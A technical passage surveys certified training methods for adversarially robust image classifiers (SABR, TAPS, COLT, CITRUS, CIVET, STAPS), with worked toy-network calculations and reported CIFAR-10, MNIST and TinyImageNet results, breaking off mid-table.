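For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.1, the small box has a radius of 0.2/255, so its centre can differ from the original image by at most 1.8/255 in any pixel. If PGD has raised a pixel by the full 2/255, the projection reduces the increase to 1.8/255. The interval for that pixel then runs from 1.6/255 to 2/255 above its original value.

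The projection keeps the small box inside the allowed region. It moves each pixel by at most τ, so the box still contains the attack point, though often at a corner. This puts the SABR loss between two familiar quantities:

adversarial loss ≤ SABR loss ≤ IBP loss.

The left inequality holds because the bounds cover every point in the small box, including x*. The right inequality holds because a smaller input box can't produce wider intervals in later layers.

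As λ approaches 0, the box shrinks to the attack point, and the SABR loss becomes the adversarial loss. At λ = 1, the ball of radius ε − τ contains only the original image x, so the box is centred on x wherever the attack ended, and the SABR loss is the IBP loss. For a fixed attack point, raising λ only adds points to the box, so the loss never falls. De Palma and colleagues call losses with these properties expressive.

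Müller and colleagues run eight PGD steps. The first four move each pixel by 0.5ε each, so together they can carry it from one end of its allowed interval to the other. The next three move it by 0.05ε each, and the last by 0.005ε. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and where this shortens a pixel's allowed interval, the small box narrows in proportion. For a black MNIST pixel, its radius is half the usual size. Training took about 7 hours on CIFAR-10 and 57 hours on TinyImageNet with a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

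The original implementation handles batch normalization a bit awkwardly. It uses averages accumulated over earlier batches during the attack but the current batch's statistics when computing the bounds, so the attack runs on a slightly different network from the one that SABR is training. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues use the current batch's statistics for both.

The small box covers almost none of the allowed region. On CIFAR-10, it takes up a fraction λ³⁰⁷² of the volume, which is about 10⁻⁴⁷⁶ even for λ = 0.7. Researchers had already propagated parts of the input region for adversarial patches and for geometric changes such as rotations, where a manageable number of parts can cover the whole region. Covering an ℓ∞ ball on CIFAR-10 would take 10³⁰⁷² boxes of a tenth its radius. SABR propagates only one box, so it depends heavily on the attack placing it well.

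The best box size varies a lot between benchmarks. In addition to the values of 0.1 and 0.7 on CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.4 on MNIST at ε = 0.1, 0.6 on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and 0.4 on TinyImageNet. Smaller values give higher natural accuracy, but how small λ can get before certified accuracy drops depends on the verifier. When λ is at least 0.5, the small box always contains the original image x, because its centre is no further than τ from x in any pixel.

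### SABR on toy network A

Toy network A has the logit difference d = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2.5, with the input (0, 0) and ε = 1. Suppose PGD ends at the corner (1, 1), where d takes its true maximum of −0.5. Since ε = 1, the radius τ equals λ. The projection moves the corner to (1 − λ, 1 − λ), so both inputs range over [1 − 2λ, 1] in the small box around that point.

The sum x₁ + x₂ is then at most 2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 2λ. The upper bound on d is therefore

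2 + 2λ − 2.5 = 2λ − 0.5.

| λ | Centre of the box | Range of x₁ and of x₂ | Upper bound on d | SABR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | (1, 1) | only the value 1 | −0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.9) | [0.8, 1] | −0.3 | 0.554 |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.75) | [0.5, 1] | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0.974 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | [−1, 1] | 1.5 | 1.701 |

The first and last rows match the adversarial loss and the IBP loss from the earlier calculation. At λ = 0.25, the bound reaches 0, which is the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, and the loss is ln 2. The true maximum of d over each of these boxes is −0.5, so any excess over 0.474 in the last column comes from interval arithmetic.

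Every point on the edge x₁ = 1 is a worst case for this network, and the bound is 2λ − 0.5 whichever one the attack finds. The bound stays the same because moving the box along the edge raises the largest value of one ReLU by as much as it lowers the largest value of the other.

### How the loss falls below the worst case

SABR makes two approximations, and their errors have opposite signs. Interval arithmetic overstates the maximum loss over the small box, and the attack may miss the worst point of the full region. In the basic version of SABR, the loss can be too low only if the attack misses that point, because otherwise the small box contains it and the SABR loss is at least the worst-case loss.

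Toy network A has a region where this happens. If PGD starts at (−0.9, 0), both ReLUs have an input of −0.9, so both are off, the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. With λ = 0.25, the projection puts the centre of the box at (−0.75, 0). Over this box, x₁ ranges over [−1, −0.5] and x₂ over [−0.25, 0.25], so neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can exceed −0.25. Both ReLUs therefore stay off over the whole box, and the bound on d is exactly −2.5. The SABR loss is 0.079, but the true worst-case loss is 0.474.

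A large enough box makes up for the bad starting point. For λ above 1/3, the box includes points where the ReLUs may be on, and the bound becomes 6λ − 4.5. The bound reaches the true maximum of −0.5 at λ = 2/3. For smaller λ, the SABR loss from this starting point is too low.

PGD draws a new random start each time the image comes up in training, so it doesn't get stuck on that image in every epoch. At λ = 0.25, the average loss over many starts is about 0.54. This is above the worst-case loss, even though a quarter of the starts get stuck and give losses far below it.

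Müller and colleagues also compared SABR's bound with exact worst cases on small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the bound was often too low, but on average it was closer to the exact value than either the interval bound over the full region or the result of a PGD attack. The PGD attack had an advantage in this comparison because it ran for 50 steps with three restarts for each wrong class, while SABR used its usual eight steps.

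### ReLU shrinking

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues weaken the bounds further by changing how intervals pass through unstable ReLUs. If the input interval of such a ReLU has the upper end u, ordinary interval arithmetic gives the output interval [0, u]. ReLU shrinking replaces it with

[0, c·u], with c = 0.8.

Intervals that lie entirely above or entirely below zero are propagated as before. The shrunken interval leaves out the top fifth of the ReLU's possible outputs, so the bounds no longer enclose every output the network can produce on the small box. This is a second source of unsoundness, besides a failed attack.

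Consider a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and the logit difference d = ReLU(x) − 0.9. At x = 1, d is 0.1, so the network is wrong there and PGD finds the error easily. Propagating the full interval with shrinking gives a ReLU output of at most 0.8 and therefore an upper bound of −0.1 on d. The training loss is then computed as if the network were correct on the whole interval, although PGD found an error in it. Shrinking can therefore push the loss below the adversarial loss, which basic SABR can't do. It also breaks the link with IBP, since λ = 1 no longer gives the IBP loss.

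The effect on toy network A is milder. With the attack point (1, 1) and λ = 0.25, only the second ReLU is unstable. Its output interval shrinks from [0, 0.5] to [0, 0.4], and the bound on d falls from 0 to −0.1. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644, still above the true value of 0.474.

Shrinking also multiplies the gradient through each unstable ReLU by 0.8, so training pushes less strongly to make that ReLU stable. The verifier uses the ordinary ReLU and the full region, so none of this affects the certificates. According to Müller and colleagues, only the network behind their main result at 2/255 used shrinking. The ablations and diagnostics therefore used slightly different networks from the main result, and they don't measure how much shrinking contributed to it.

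### How much the position of the box matters

An ablation at ε = 2/255 with λ = 0.05 shows the attack's contribution much more clearly. Müller and colleagues changed one part of SABR at a time and evaluated each network on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Variant | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Box centred on the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
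| Box at a random position | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Box placed with FGSM | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| No projection, so the box can stick out | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Tighter CROWN-IBP bounds on the box | 80.3% | 56.7% |

Without an attack, certified accuracy drops by more than half. Centering the box at a random position is hardly better than centering it on the original image, because the image has so many pixels. Suppose that near x, the logit difference d is a linear function that depends equally strongly on each of the 3,072 pixel values. A random perturbation mostly cancels itself out, because some pixel changes raise d and others lower it. In the worst perturbation, every pixel change moves d the same way, so d changes about √(3 · 3,072) = 96 times as much. Real networks aren't this regular, but the gap is large enough that a small box in a random position is very unlikely to be near the worst case.

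Having an attack matters much more than its quality. Replacing the eight-step attack with FGSM, which takes a single step, lowered certified accuracy by 2.8 points. Leaving out the projection raised it by 0.9 points, but that difference is nine images out of 1,000 and could easily be noise. A box that extends outside the original input region gives a higher loss. In toy network A with λ = 0.25, for example, the box around (1, 1) would reach 1.25 in both inputs, and the bound on d would be 0.5 instead of 0.

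The last row adds to the evidence against training on tighter bounds. CROWN-IBP combines interval bounds with linear relaxations, which generally makes the bounds tighter, but certified accuracy fell by 4.3 points. A small box apparently doesn't remove the optimization problems that come with tighter relaxations.

The position of the box matters less after training. In networks trained with SABR or IBP, the loss was higher on boxes around attack points than on boxes around clean images, especially for small boxes, but this difference was small compared with the differences between training methods. This is the hoped-for result, since training is meant to limit how much an attack can increase the loss.

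### Gradients and ReLU states

If SABR reduces over-regularization, its loss should move the weights in a direction that also helps on clean images. Müller and colleagues' gradient comparison on clean images at ε = 2/255 supports this, and they also ran the comparison on adversarial examples. The SABR network used λ = 0.05. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between the gradient of each network's own training loss and the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy.

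| Ordinary cross-entropy computed on | IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.80 | 0.91 |

When the cosine is 0.56, a small gradient step lowers the clean loss 56% as much as a step of the same length along the clean gradient. With SABR it's 81%, so much less of each step goes into changes that don't help clean accuracy.

The second row is weaker evidence because the SABR loss turns into the adversarial loss as λ goes to 0, so a high similarity at λ = 0.05 is close to guaranteed. The first row is more informative, but it compares different losses on different networks, so part of the gap may come from the weights rather than the loss. Müller and colleagues give no value for PGD training, and without one it's hard to tell how much of the difference between 0.81 and 1 is due to robustness itself.

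The ReLU counts at 2/255 show how much changes between a single image and the full box of radius ε.

| Training method | Active on the image | Inactive on the image | Active over the full box | Inactive over the full box | Unstable over the full box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 73.8% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 64.1% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 63.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

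The SABR network resembles the PGD network on clean images, but over the full box it is much more like the IBP network. Although SABR training propagates only small boxes at this radius, about 96% of the ReLUs stay fixed over the full box. This helps certification because a branch-and-bound verifier splits cases on unstable ReLUs. The SABR network has about three times as many unstable ReLUs as the IBP network, but the PGD network has about 18 times as many as the SABR network.

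Many of the 65.5% of ReLUs counted as unstable for PGD may never switch within the region. Müller and colleagues used interval bounds to decide which ReLUs are unstable, and those bounds are extremely loose for a PGD-trained network. The network is hard to certify either way, but the count reflects the limits of interval bounds more than the network's behavior.

Over the full region, the SABR network's interval loss was much higher than the IBP network's. On boxes of the size used in SABR training, its loss was much lower and closer to its loss on clean images. Training therefore had less to gain from narrowing the intervals and could do more to improve classification. The tighter DeepPoly bounds considerably reduced the SABR network's loss, which suggests that such networks need a better verifier than plain intervals.

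### Small boxes for other perturbations and networks

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses small boxes outside the standard ℓ∞ setting. Its method, CURE, trains a network against several types of perturbation and takes its λ for the ℓ∞ part from the SABR paper. For ℓ2 perturbations, which have a limited Euclidean length, CURE still propagates an ℓ∞ box, so the bounds are looser than they would be for the ℓ2 ball itself.

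A bigger change is needed for universal perturbations. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many images when an attacker adds it to each of them. It is often more practical than a separate attack on every image, because the attacker can prepare it in advance. Ordinary robust training minimizes the average of each image's own worst-case loss. For a universal perturbation u, the maximum and the average change places:

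maximum over u of [ average over images of L(x + u, y) ].

The highest average loss that a single pattern can cause across all images is never larger than the average of the images' separate worst-case losses. It is usually smaller, because one pattern usually isn't the worst choice for every image. Training against the separate worst cases therefore regularizes the network more than defending against a single shared pattern requires.

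Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, exploit the difference with a method called CITRUS. Because a perturbation that fools the network on only one image is hardly universal, they concentrate on perturbations that fool it on at least two. Any perturbation that fools it on both image i and image j is among those that fool it on j. CITRUS therefore attacks each image in a batch and records the perturbation vⱼ that it finds. For image i, it adds up the IBP losses on small boxes around xᵢ + vⱼ for every other image j. Like SABR, it uses small boxes to roughly approximate a set of harmful perturbations that can't be computed efficiently, so its loss isn't a guaranteed upper bound either.

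The certified figures below are proven lower bounds on accuracy when groups of five images face the same perturbation, so they aren't comparable with ordinary certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Natural, SABR | Natural, CITRUS | Certified (universal), SABR | Certified (universal), CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24% | 83.45% | 65.38% | 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38% | 63.12% | 41.57% | 39.88% |
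| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85% | 35.62% | 21.53% | 26.27% |

CITRUS has higher natural accuracy in all three rows, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 1.7 points lower. In an ablation at that radius, Xu and Singh added each image's own box back into the loss. Natural accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, slightly below SABR's, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. The gain in natural accuracy therefore comes from leaving out the own box, which dominates the loss and provides most of the regularization. The drawbacks are that the number of boxes grows with the square of the batch size and that the network is no longer trained to resist an attacker who can tailor a perturbation to each image.

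The small-box idea also applies to networks that aren't classifiers. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, draws a sample from it and reconstructs the image from the sample. Because the draw is random, one input can produce many outputs, so interval bounds don't apply directly. Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) address this with CIVET, introduced in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*. They first use IBP to bound the mean and standard deviation of the distribution over all allowed perturbations. Then they choose an interval that captures a set share of the probability for every distribution within those bounds. For example, if the mean lies between 0 and 1 and the standard deviation is at most 2, the interval from −3.54 to 4.54 always captures at least 95%. A second round of IBP propagates this interval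 through the rest of the network to bound the reconstruction error.

Combining CIVET with SABR changes only the input. Xu and colleagues look for a damaging perturbation of up to 0.9ε, put a box of radius 0.1ε around the perturbed image, and run CIVET on that box. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mean squared error on clean images fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, about 13%, while the certified error fell from 0.0153 to 0.0151. They call the test preliminary and report it for one setting, so the improvement on clean images is promising, but the certified gain is too small to matter much.

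## Attacking hidden layers inside interval bounds (COLT, TAPS and STAPS)

SABR runs interval arithmetic through the whole network but starts from a smaller box. COLT, TAPS and STAPS compute bounds only up to a hidden layer, then run an attack inside the resulting region and through the remaining layers. The attack produces a set of hidden activations, called a latent adversarial example, instead of an image. Because the bounds are loose, there may be no allowed image that produces these activations.

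### COLT trains the network in stages

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) presents convex layer-wise adversarial training (COLT), which combines a verifier and an adversary. The verifier encloses the network's possible activations in a convex region, and the adversary searches that region for points that make verification fail. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified and 78.4% natural accuracy, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best competing method at the time.

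COLT encloses the activations in zonotopes, which are tighter than boxes. A zonotope is the set of all points

centre + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1,

where the gᵢ are fixed vectors. Two neurons that depend on the same input share the same eᵢ, so their effects can cancel. In toy network A, e₁ and e₂ are simply the inputs x₁ and x₂. Both ReLUs have an input in [−2, 2], and the standard zonotope for such a ReLU is a band around a line of slope ½:

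z₁ = ½(e₁ + e₂) + ½ + ½e₃

z₂ = ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½ + ½e₄

The new terms e₃ and e₄ cover the error of replacing each ReLU by a line. In the sum z₁ + z₂, the e₂ terms cancel, leaving e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄. This is at most 3, so d is at most 0.5, halfway between the true maximum of −0.5 and the interval bound of 1.5.

The fullest account of the training procedure comes from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. The first stage is ordinary adversarial training with some extra penalties. COLT then freezes the first layer, computes a zonotope around its outputs, and trains the later layers against attacks inside the zonotope. The next stage freezes the second layer as well and moves the attack one layer further in. The loss at stage j is

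κ · (attack loss after layer j + ρⱼ · instability penalty) + (1 − κ) · (attack loss after layer j − 1) + ℓ1 penalty.

The weight κ rises from 0 to 1 early in each stage, so the attack moves gradually from one layer to the next. The instability penalty applies to the first layer that is still trainable. For a ReLU with input in [l, u], the penalty is −l · u if the ReLU is unstable and zero otherwise. For example, the penalty is 4 for an input interval of [−2, 2] but only 0.2 for [−0.1, 2]. This product is the area of the zonotope's band, so lowering it tightens the next stage's region.

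COLT's main weakness is that training against the latent attack can't change the frozen layers. A latent adversarial example might exist only because an early layer has loose bounds, but the later layers still have to learn to resist it. Mao and colleagues conclude in the TAPS paper that COLT never trains the early layers for precise bounds. This slightly overstates the problem, because the instability penalty does push each layer towards tighter bounds just before COLT freezes it. But the penalty covers only the ReLUs of one layer and doesn't account for how their errors affect the final classification.

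Training in stages is also slow, and it is awkward because each stage can have its own training radius, learning rate and penalty weight. The original code took about 48 hours to train a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2.1 million parameters at 2/255. De Palma and colleagues cut this to 8.5 hours by rewriting the code in a different software framework, so the implementation accounted for much of the training time. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), which published the COLT code, warns that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, and the code needs Gurobi, a commercial solver, for certification.

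It is also unclear how much the latent attacks contribute to COLT's results. De Palma and colleagues' method, IBP-R, attacks only the input image, over a region about twice as large as the one to be verified (2.1 times the radius at 2/255). It adds a similar instability penalty for all layers at once, computed from plain intervals. At 2/255, IBP-R reached 61.97% certified and 78.19% natural accuracy after 2.6 hours of training. COLT, retrained and then certified with the same verifier, reached 61.88% and 78.37%. De Palma and colleagues tuned IBP-R on the test images, a common practice in this field, but used the published settings for COLT, so the comparison slightly favours IBP-R. Even so, a large attack region and stable ReLUs seem to account for most of what COLT achieved at this radius.

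### TAPS joins the two parts

TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks) keeps the latent attack but trains all layers together. It also goes back from zonotopes to plain intervals. Mao and colleagues compute the loss for an image x with true class y as follows:

1. Split the network into a feature extractor, which contains the first layers, and a classifier, which contains the rest.
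2. Propagate the full box of radius ε around x through the feature extractor with IBP. This gives an interval for each of its outputs, and together these intervals form the latent box.
3. For each wrong class i, run PGD inside the latent box to find the point ẑ that makes the logit difference dᵢ as large as possible.
4. Insert these largest values into the cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σ e^dᵢ).

The TAPS loss reduces to the IBP loss when the feature extractor is the whole network, because no layers are left to attack. When the classifier is the whole network, the latent box is the input box, and TAPS becomes a form of adversarial training.

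The TAPS loss is never above the IBP loss, because IBP would bound dᵢ over the whole latent box and the attack only tries points inside it. The TAPS loss can fall below the worst-case loss only when the attack misses the maximum of dᵢ over the box. The box contains the activations of every allowed image, so that maximum is at least as high as the true one. Mao and colleagues describe the attack's underestimate as cancelling the intervals' overestimate. This is true for the total error, but a good latent attack removes only the looseness that arises in the classifier and leaves the looseness from the feature extractor in the loss.

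Toy network A shows this limit. If we split it after the two ReLUs, the latent box is [0, 2] for both z₁ and z₂, and the classifier computes d = z₁ + z₂ − 2.5. The gradient points towards larger z₁ and z₂ everywhere, so the attack ends at (2, 2), where d = 1.5. No image produces this point, but it lies in the latent box, so TAPS returns the IBP bound. The same happens whenever the classifier is a single linear layer and the attack finds the best corner, because interval bounds on one linear layer are exact.

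Now keep the first layer and give the classifier a ReLU layer of its own. Call this toy network B:

d = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) + ReLU(z₂ − z₁) − 2.5

The two ReLUs add up to the distance between z₁ and z₂, and they are never both active. The largest distance within the latent box is 2, at (2, 0) and (0, 2), which gives d = −0.5. The input (1, 1) produces the point (2, 0), so −0.5 is also the true maximum of d. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately by 2, so its upper bound on d is 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.5. For network B, the TAPS loss is 0.474, equal to the worst-case loss, but the IBP loss is 1.701.

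A random start almost always leads the attack to one of the two good corners. Starting at the centre of the latent box would not work, because z₁ = z₂ there, so both ReLUs have an input of 0, where software usually sets the gradient to zero.

### One attack for each wrong class

Ordinary PGD searches for a single point with the highest cross-entropy. Running it once in the latent box would take less compute than attacking each class separately, but the point with the highest cross-entropy is not always misclassified.

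Suppose there are two wrong classes and that the attack can reach three points in the latent box:

| Point | d₁ | d₂ | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.03 | correct |
| Q | 0.3 | −2 | 0.91 | wrong |
| R | −2 | 0.3 | 0.91 | wrong |

A single attack returns P, because two near-misses give a higher loss than one clear error. The network classifies P correctly, so the attack makes the network look robust. Separate attacks on d₁ and d₂ find Q and R. TAPS then combines the two maxima, both 0.3, into a loss of ln(1 + 2e^0.3) = 1.31. Mao and colleagues call this the multi-estimator attack. If the attacks are optimal, the maxima are all negative exactly when the classifier gets every point in the latent box right.

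Like the IBP loss, this loss has the disadvantage of treating maxima from different points as though they occurred at the same point. It also requires more computation, because CIFAR-10 needs nine attacks per image and TinyImageNet needs 199, although each attack runs only through the classifier part of the network.

In practice, separate attacks mainly make training more stable. Mao and colleagues compared them with a single attack on MNIST at ε = 0.3. The best certified accuracy came with one ReLU layer in the classifier, where separate attacks gave 97.94% natural and 93.62% certified accuracy. At that split, training with a single attack collapsed every time, and natural accuracy ended at 31.47%. With three or six ReLU layers, separate attacks improved certified accuracy over the single attack by only 0.12 and 0.29 points, respectively.

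### Getting a gradient through the attack

Training the feature extractor in TAPS requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the ends of the latent box. The loss depends on them through the latent adversarial example ẑ, but PGD, which finds ẑ, has no useful derivative with respect to them. TAPS therefore uses a substitute derivative, which Mao and colleagues call the gradient connector.

They first assume that each coordinate of ẑ depends only on its own interval. This is exact for a one-step attack, apart from the choice of starting point, because PGD clips each coordinate separately and the step uses only the sign of the gradient. For several steps it is an approximation. It remains to choose how strongly one coordinate ẑ follows the lower end l and the upper end u of its interval:

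derivative with respect to l = max(0, 1 − (ẑ − l) / (c · (u − l)))

derivative with respect to u = max(0, 1 − (u − ẑ) / (c · (u − l)))

The constant c sets how far into the interval each end's influence extends. At the standard setting, c = 0.5, each end influences only the nearer half.

For example, if the interval [l, u] is [0, 2], the latent point ẑ is 0.4 and c is 0.5, then c · (u − l) = 1. The point is 0.4 from the lower end, so the derivative of ẑ with respect to the lower end is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. It is 1.6 from the upper end, which would give 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so that derivative is set to 0. If the loss has a gradient of g with respect to ẑ, the lower end receives 0.6g and the upper end receives nothing.

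Other values of c give these results for the same point:

| Connector | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Binary (c = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Linear (c = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The binary connector passes on a gradient only when ẑ lies exactly on the edge of the box. It is the most faithful choice in one sense, because moving an end that the attack never reached usually doesn't move ẑ. But many latent points lie inside the box, so the feature extractor would get few gradients, and they would switch on and off abruptly as a point touched or left the edge. The linear connector always passes on a gradient, even to the far end of the interval, where a change would make little sense. With c = 0.5, only the nearer end gets a gradient, which fades to zero towards the middle.

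Mao and colleagues tested different values of c and found that the binary connector gave poor natural accuracy. They judged the fit by TAPS accuracy, the share of images for which the network classifies all the latent adversarial examples correctly. TAPS accuracy peaked at c = 0.5. The experiment supports the choice reasonably well, though it uses TAPS accuracy as a stand-in for certified accuracy.

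If an interval has zero width, as for a ReLU that is always off, each end receives half of the gradient. The two halves add up to the ordinary gradient at a single point, so the connector has no effect.

In toy network B, the resulting gradient differs from that of the IBP loss. Suppose the latent attack ends at (2, 0). The TAPS loss then has a gradient of 0.38 with respect to the upper end of z₁ and zero with respect to the upper end of z₂, while the IBP loss has a gradient of 0.82 with respect to both. The lower ends are already at 0, where the ReLU is flat, so they have no effect on the first layer. A TAPS step therefore narrows only the z₁ interval, while an IBP step narrows both and has more than twice the gradient on z₁. A different random start would lead the attack to (0, 2) and reverse the roles of z₁ and z₂.

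### Multiplying TAPS by IBP

A network trained on the TAPS loss alone is very hard to certify, as the MNIST experiment at ε = 0.3 showed. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020), which had earlier combined latent attacks with bound-based losses, gives a plausible reason. Strong latent adversarial examples were easy to find when the bounds were loose, and they often lay far from the edge of the enclosing region. Lowering the loss at such a point doesn't necessarily tighten the bounds.

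TAPS handles this by multiplying its loss by the IBP loss:

L = L_TAPS · L_IBP.

The product is small if either factor is small, so an image that IBP can already certify adds little. Mao and colleagues intend the IBP loss to deal with the easy images and the TAPS loss with the hard ones. They also change the gradient of the product by giving the TAPS part an extra weight w:

gradient = 2/(1 + w) · [ w · L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP ].

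With w = 1, this is the ordinary product rule. With the default w = 5, the TAPS gradient gets more than 5 times the weight of the IBP gradient, because the formula also multiplies the TAPS gradient by the IBP loss, which is at least as large as the TAPS loss. For toy network B, the ratio is 5 · 1.701 / 0.474, or about 18.

The split between easy and hard images is weaker in the implementation. To reduce noise, Mao and colleagues average each loss over a batch before multiplying, so every image in the batch gets the same two weights. They prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged if an image's loss and its gradient are independent. But images with a higher cross-entropy tend to have larger gradients, so independence is doubtful. If it did hold, weighting images individually would make no difference on average, so hard images would get no special treatment even then. The product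 is probably better understood as a weighted sum whose weights adjust automatically during training.

The best weight depends on the dataset. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy peaked at w = 5. On TinyImageNet, it was 19.72% with IBP alone, 20.82% at w = 5, 20.89% at w = 10 and 20.44% at w = 20, so the exact weight matters little there unless it is extreme.

TAPS uses the product loss only after ε has reached its target. While ε is rising, it trains on the IBP loss with the warm-up penalties from Shi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the switch happens halfway through the 160 epochs. The latent attacks therefore start from a network that already has fairly tight interval bounds.

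Choosing between trained networks normally requires running the slow verifier on each one. Mao and colleagues use TAPS accuracy instead, which correlated with certified accuracy across their trained networks at 0.91 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. A correlation that high is easier to get when the networks differ widely, but the average gap between the two accuracies on CIFAR-10 was also only 0.3 percentage points. TAPS accuracy therefore seems safe to use for picking settings.

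### Where to split the network

The split position is the main setting in TAPS. Moving it earlier weakens the regularization because the attack covers more layers and interval propagation covers fewer. Mao and colleagues trained versions of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with every possible number of ReLU layers in the classifier, from none (plain IBP) to all six, and certified each network with MN-BaB.

| ReLU layers in the classifier | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
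|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27% | 56.14% | 48.15% | 34.60% |
| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 47.28% | 33.12% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 48.76% | 33.12% |
| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 50.19% | 34.35% |
| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 50.20% | 33.72% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 51.03% | 34.44% |

At 2/255, the results fit the over-regularization argument. Natural accuracy rises with every layer assigned to the attack, and certified accuracy rises almost as steadily until the fifth. The 5.4-point gain over IBP is large, but smaller than the 8.7 points in the TAPS paper's headline comparison, because that comparison uses an older published IBP result of 52.85%. The gain also depends on a precise verifier, since interval bounds alone certify just 24.36% for the five-layer split.

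At 8/255, TAPS may not improve on IBP at all. The best split beats IBP by half a point in the table, but when Mao and colleagues repeated the TAPS training three times, certified accuracy averaged 34.57% (standard deviation 0.46 points), which is practically the same as in the single IBP run.

The drop after the first ReLU layer at 8/255 occurs because the networks trained with more ReLU layers in the classifier failed to minimize their own loss. A network trained with a given split should have the highest TAPS accuracy for that split, because its training loss measures this. This held at 2/255 and on MNIST, but at 8/255 the network trained with one ReLU layer in the classifier had the highest TAPS accuracy at every split. Mao and colleagues attribute the failure to a harder optimization problem, and suspect that the IBP factor also starts to dominate the product. Tighter convex relaxations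 have a similar problem.

On MNIST, the best classifier had three ReLU layers at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.3. Overall, larger classifiers work better at smaller radii. This makes sense because when the input box is small, less training is needed to keep the intervals narrow.

A larger classifier also makes training slower. On CIFAR-10 with an RTX 3090 graphics card, TAPS took 7.5 hours at 8/255 with one ReLU layer in the classifier and 39 hours at 2/255 with five. On TinyImageNet, moving from one ReLU layer to two increased the training time from 3.5 to 11 days and raised certified accuracy only from 20.82% to 20.84%.

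### How strong the latent attack must be

The latent attack's settings matter less than one might expect. Mao and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and ran each attack from one or three random starts. The table gives certified accuracy.

| PGD steps | One start | Three starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.36% | 93.47% |
| 5 | 93.15% | 93.55% |
| 20 | 93.62% | 93.52% |
| 100 | 93.46% | 93.55% |

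IBP alone reached 93.15%, so even a one-step attack gave a small improvement. They read the table as showing a slight benefit from stronger attacks, but the numbers don't rise consistently with the number of steps and span less than half a point. With three starts, the results barely differ.

This robustness to weak attacks may not carry over to other settings. The standard network at ε = 0.3 has only one ReLU layer in the classifier, so the attack works on a fairly simple function. With five ReLU layers, as on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a weak attack can more easily miss the worst point. The experiment didn't test that case.

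### Did joint training beat COLT?

Mao and colleagues present the improvement over COLT as evidence for joint training. At 8/255, TAPS reaches 35.10% certified accuracy and COLT reaches 27.5%, but plain IBP also beats COLT by about seven points.

At 2/255, the comparison is much closer. TAPS had a higher certified accuracy than Balunovic and Vechev published for COLT (61.56% against 60.5%) but a lower natural accuracy (75.09% against 78.4%). Mao and colleagues suggest that COLT's tighter zonotopes may explain the latter difference. De Palma and colleagues later trained COLT networks and certified them with a newer verifier, which gave a certified accuracy of 61.88%. With that result, COLT was ahead of TAPS in both accuracies, using a network about an eighth the size of CNN7.

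Joint training made latent attacks practical for larger networks and gave much better results at large radii, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes better use of those attacks at a radius of 2/255.

### STAPS adds a small box

TAPS propagates the full input box through the early layers and relaxes only the later ones, whereas SABR relaxes all layers by shrinking the input box. Interval errors still grow with depth in SABR, so a box large enough to regularize the first layers may over-regularize the last ones.

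STAPS combines TAPS and SABR. It places a small box around an adversarial example, as SABR does, propagates it through the feature extractor, and runs the latent attacks in the resulting latent box. It also replaces the IBP loss in the product with the SABR loss. The small box can be somewhat larger than in SABR alone, since the attack avoids the errors that would otherwise build up in the last layers.

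The two toy networks show how the methods complement each other. Assume the attack on the input ends at (1, 1) and the small box has half the full radius (λ = 0.5), so x₁ and x₂ both range over [0, 1]. The table gives the estimate of the largest d when the latent attack finds the best point.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SABR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
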